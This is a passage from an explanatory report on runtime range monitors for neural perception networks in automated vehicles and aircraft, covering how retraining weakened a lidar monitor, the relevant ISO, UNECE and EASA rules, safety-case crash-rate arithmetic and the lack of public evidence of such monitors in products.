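Without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 in the heavier traffic, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for version 2 to 0.174 for version 5. A developer who assumed the monitor still worked as well as it did for version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

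This is probably because training removes the hazards that are also easy for the monitor to handle. Suppose an early version causes 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, each of which leads to a crash unless the monitor prevents it. If the monitor prevents 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, it prevents 74 of 100 crashes, and 26 remain. If training then cuts the easy hazards to 20 but doesn't change the number of hard ones, the monitor prevents only 20 of 40 crashes. The vehicle is still safer, with 20 crashes instead of 26. But if the new version also causes more hard hazards, say 30 instead of 20, then 29 crashes remain and the vehicle is more dangerous than before.

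Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, and don't claim that it is common. Their car still drove very badly, crashing every few kilometres. The replay method also leaves out accidents that the monitor might cause, although the researchers note that rear-end collisions after hard braking are frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles.

The problem is probably worse for range monitors. The lidar monitor measured the same distances after every update, but retraining changes what a network's activations mean. Developers would have to record new ranges for each version and test the network and monitor together again.

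### Standards and regulation

Safety standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers those caused by faults in electronic systems, such as a flipped bit. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers those that arise when nothing is broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera network misses a pedestrian in glare. Developers following it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, builds on both for vehicles that use AI.

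ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries. Among other arrangements, it describes using a conventional safety function to supervise equipment controlled by AI, as the lidar monitor did. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC began the TS 22440 series as its successor to set requirements.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

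The framework has two legal forms, a proposed Global Technical Regulation and draft UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the first, which requires a safety management system; validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads; and monitoring and reporting after release. A notice from the United Nations (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the second on 28 July 2026 and that it will count as adopted after a six-month period for objections. That period was still running in early December. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426.

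The main guidance in European aviation is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024). It covers machine learning that assists people or makes decisions under human oversight. Dario and colleagues quote its definition of an operational design domain (the conditions that developers designed the system for) and cite the paper to support monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs.

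The researchers' own runway data show why developers need to check recorded ranges against the domain a system is meant for. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay within the intended landing approach, so they removed the rest before training. Otherwise the network's recorded ranges would have included values from approaches that the aircraft should never fly.

EASA has since begun to turn guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, a response to the EU's AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the proposal as a first step, with a second planned for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

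### What a range monitor can contribute to a safety case

Salvi and colleagues work through a safety case for a stopped car ahead. They estimate that the detector misses an object in 23% of images taken in permitted conditions, assume a stopped car every 500 metres, and count every miss as a crash. At 40 km/h and ten images a second, the car covers 1.1 metres per image. The estimated crash rate per image is therefore

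0.23 × 1.1/500 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴

which is about 18 crashes an hour. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, since the tracker bridges most single misses, but it shows where a monitor would enter the argument. A range monitor that caught 20% of the misses, as the logit monitor did with the runway detector's errors, would lower the estimate to about 15 an hour. Even this reduction assumes that every alarm comes in time and leads to a safe response.

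For memory faults, the same calculation is far more favourable. A range check that catches 99.7% of the errors caused by flipped weight bits reduces undetected errors by a factor of more than 300, and developers can test this by flipping bits themselves. A range monitor can also support a formal proof by checking that values stay inside the region the proof covers. An engineer could defend both claims to a regulator, but the absence of an alarm would not show that the network has detected every pedestrian.

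Low availability further limits the credit a safety case can give to monitors. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors to catch about half of the runway detector's errors, and concluded that such systems are still not available often enough for safety-critical use. If a developer loosens the monitors' limits to restore availability, the monitors will catch fewer errors, and the safety case has to account for this.

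### Use in products

There appears to be no public evidence that any car, drone or aircraft in regular service compares its perception network's activations or logits with ranges established during development. The closest examples are experiments, such as Cheng's vehicle on a laboratory race track and the real-vehicle trials by Aslam and colleagues, whose monitors compare several networks with each other. Manufacturers may well use range checks without disclosing them, most plausibly to catch memory faults.
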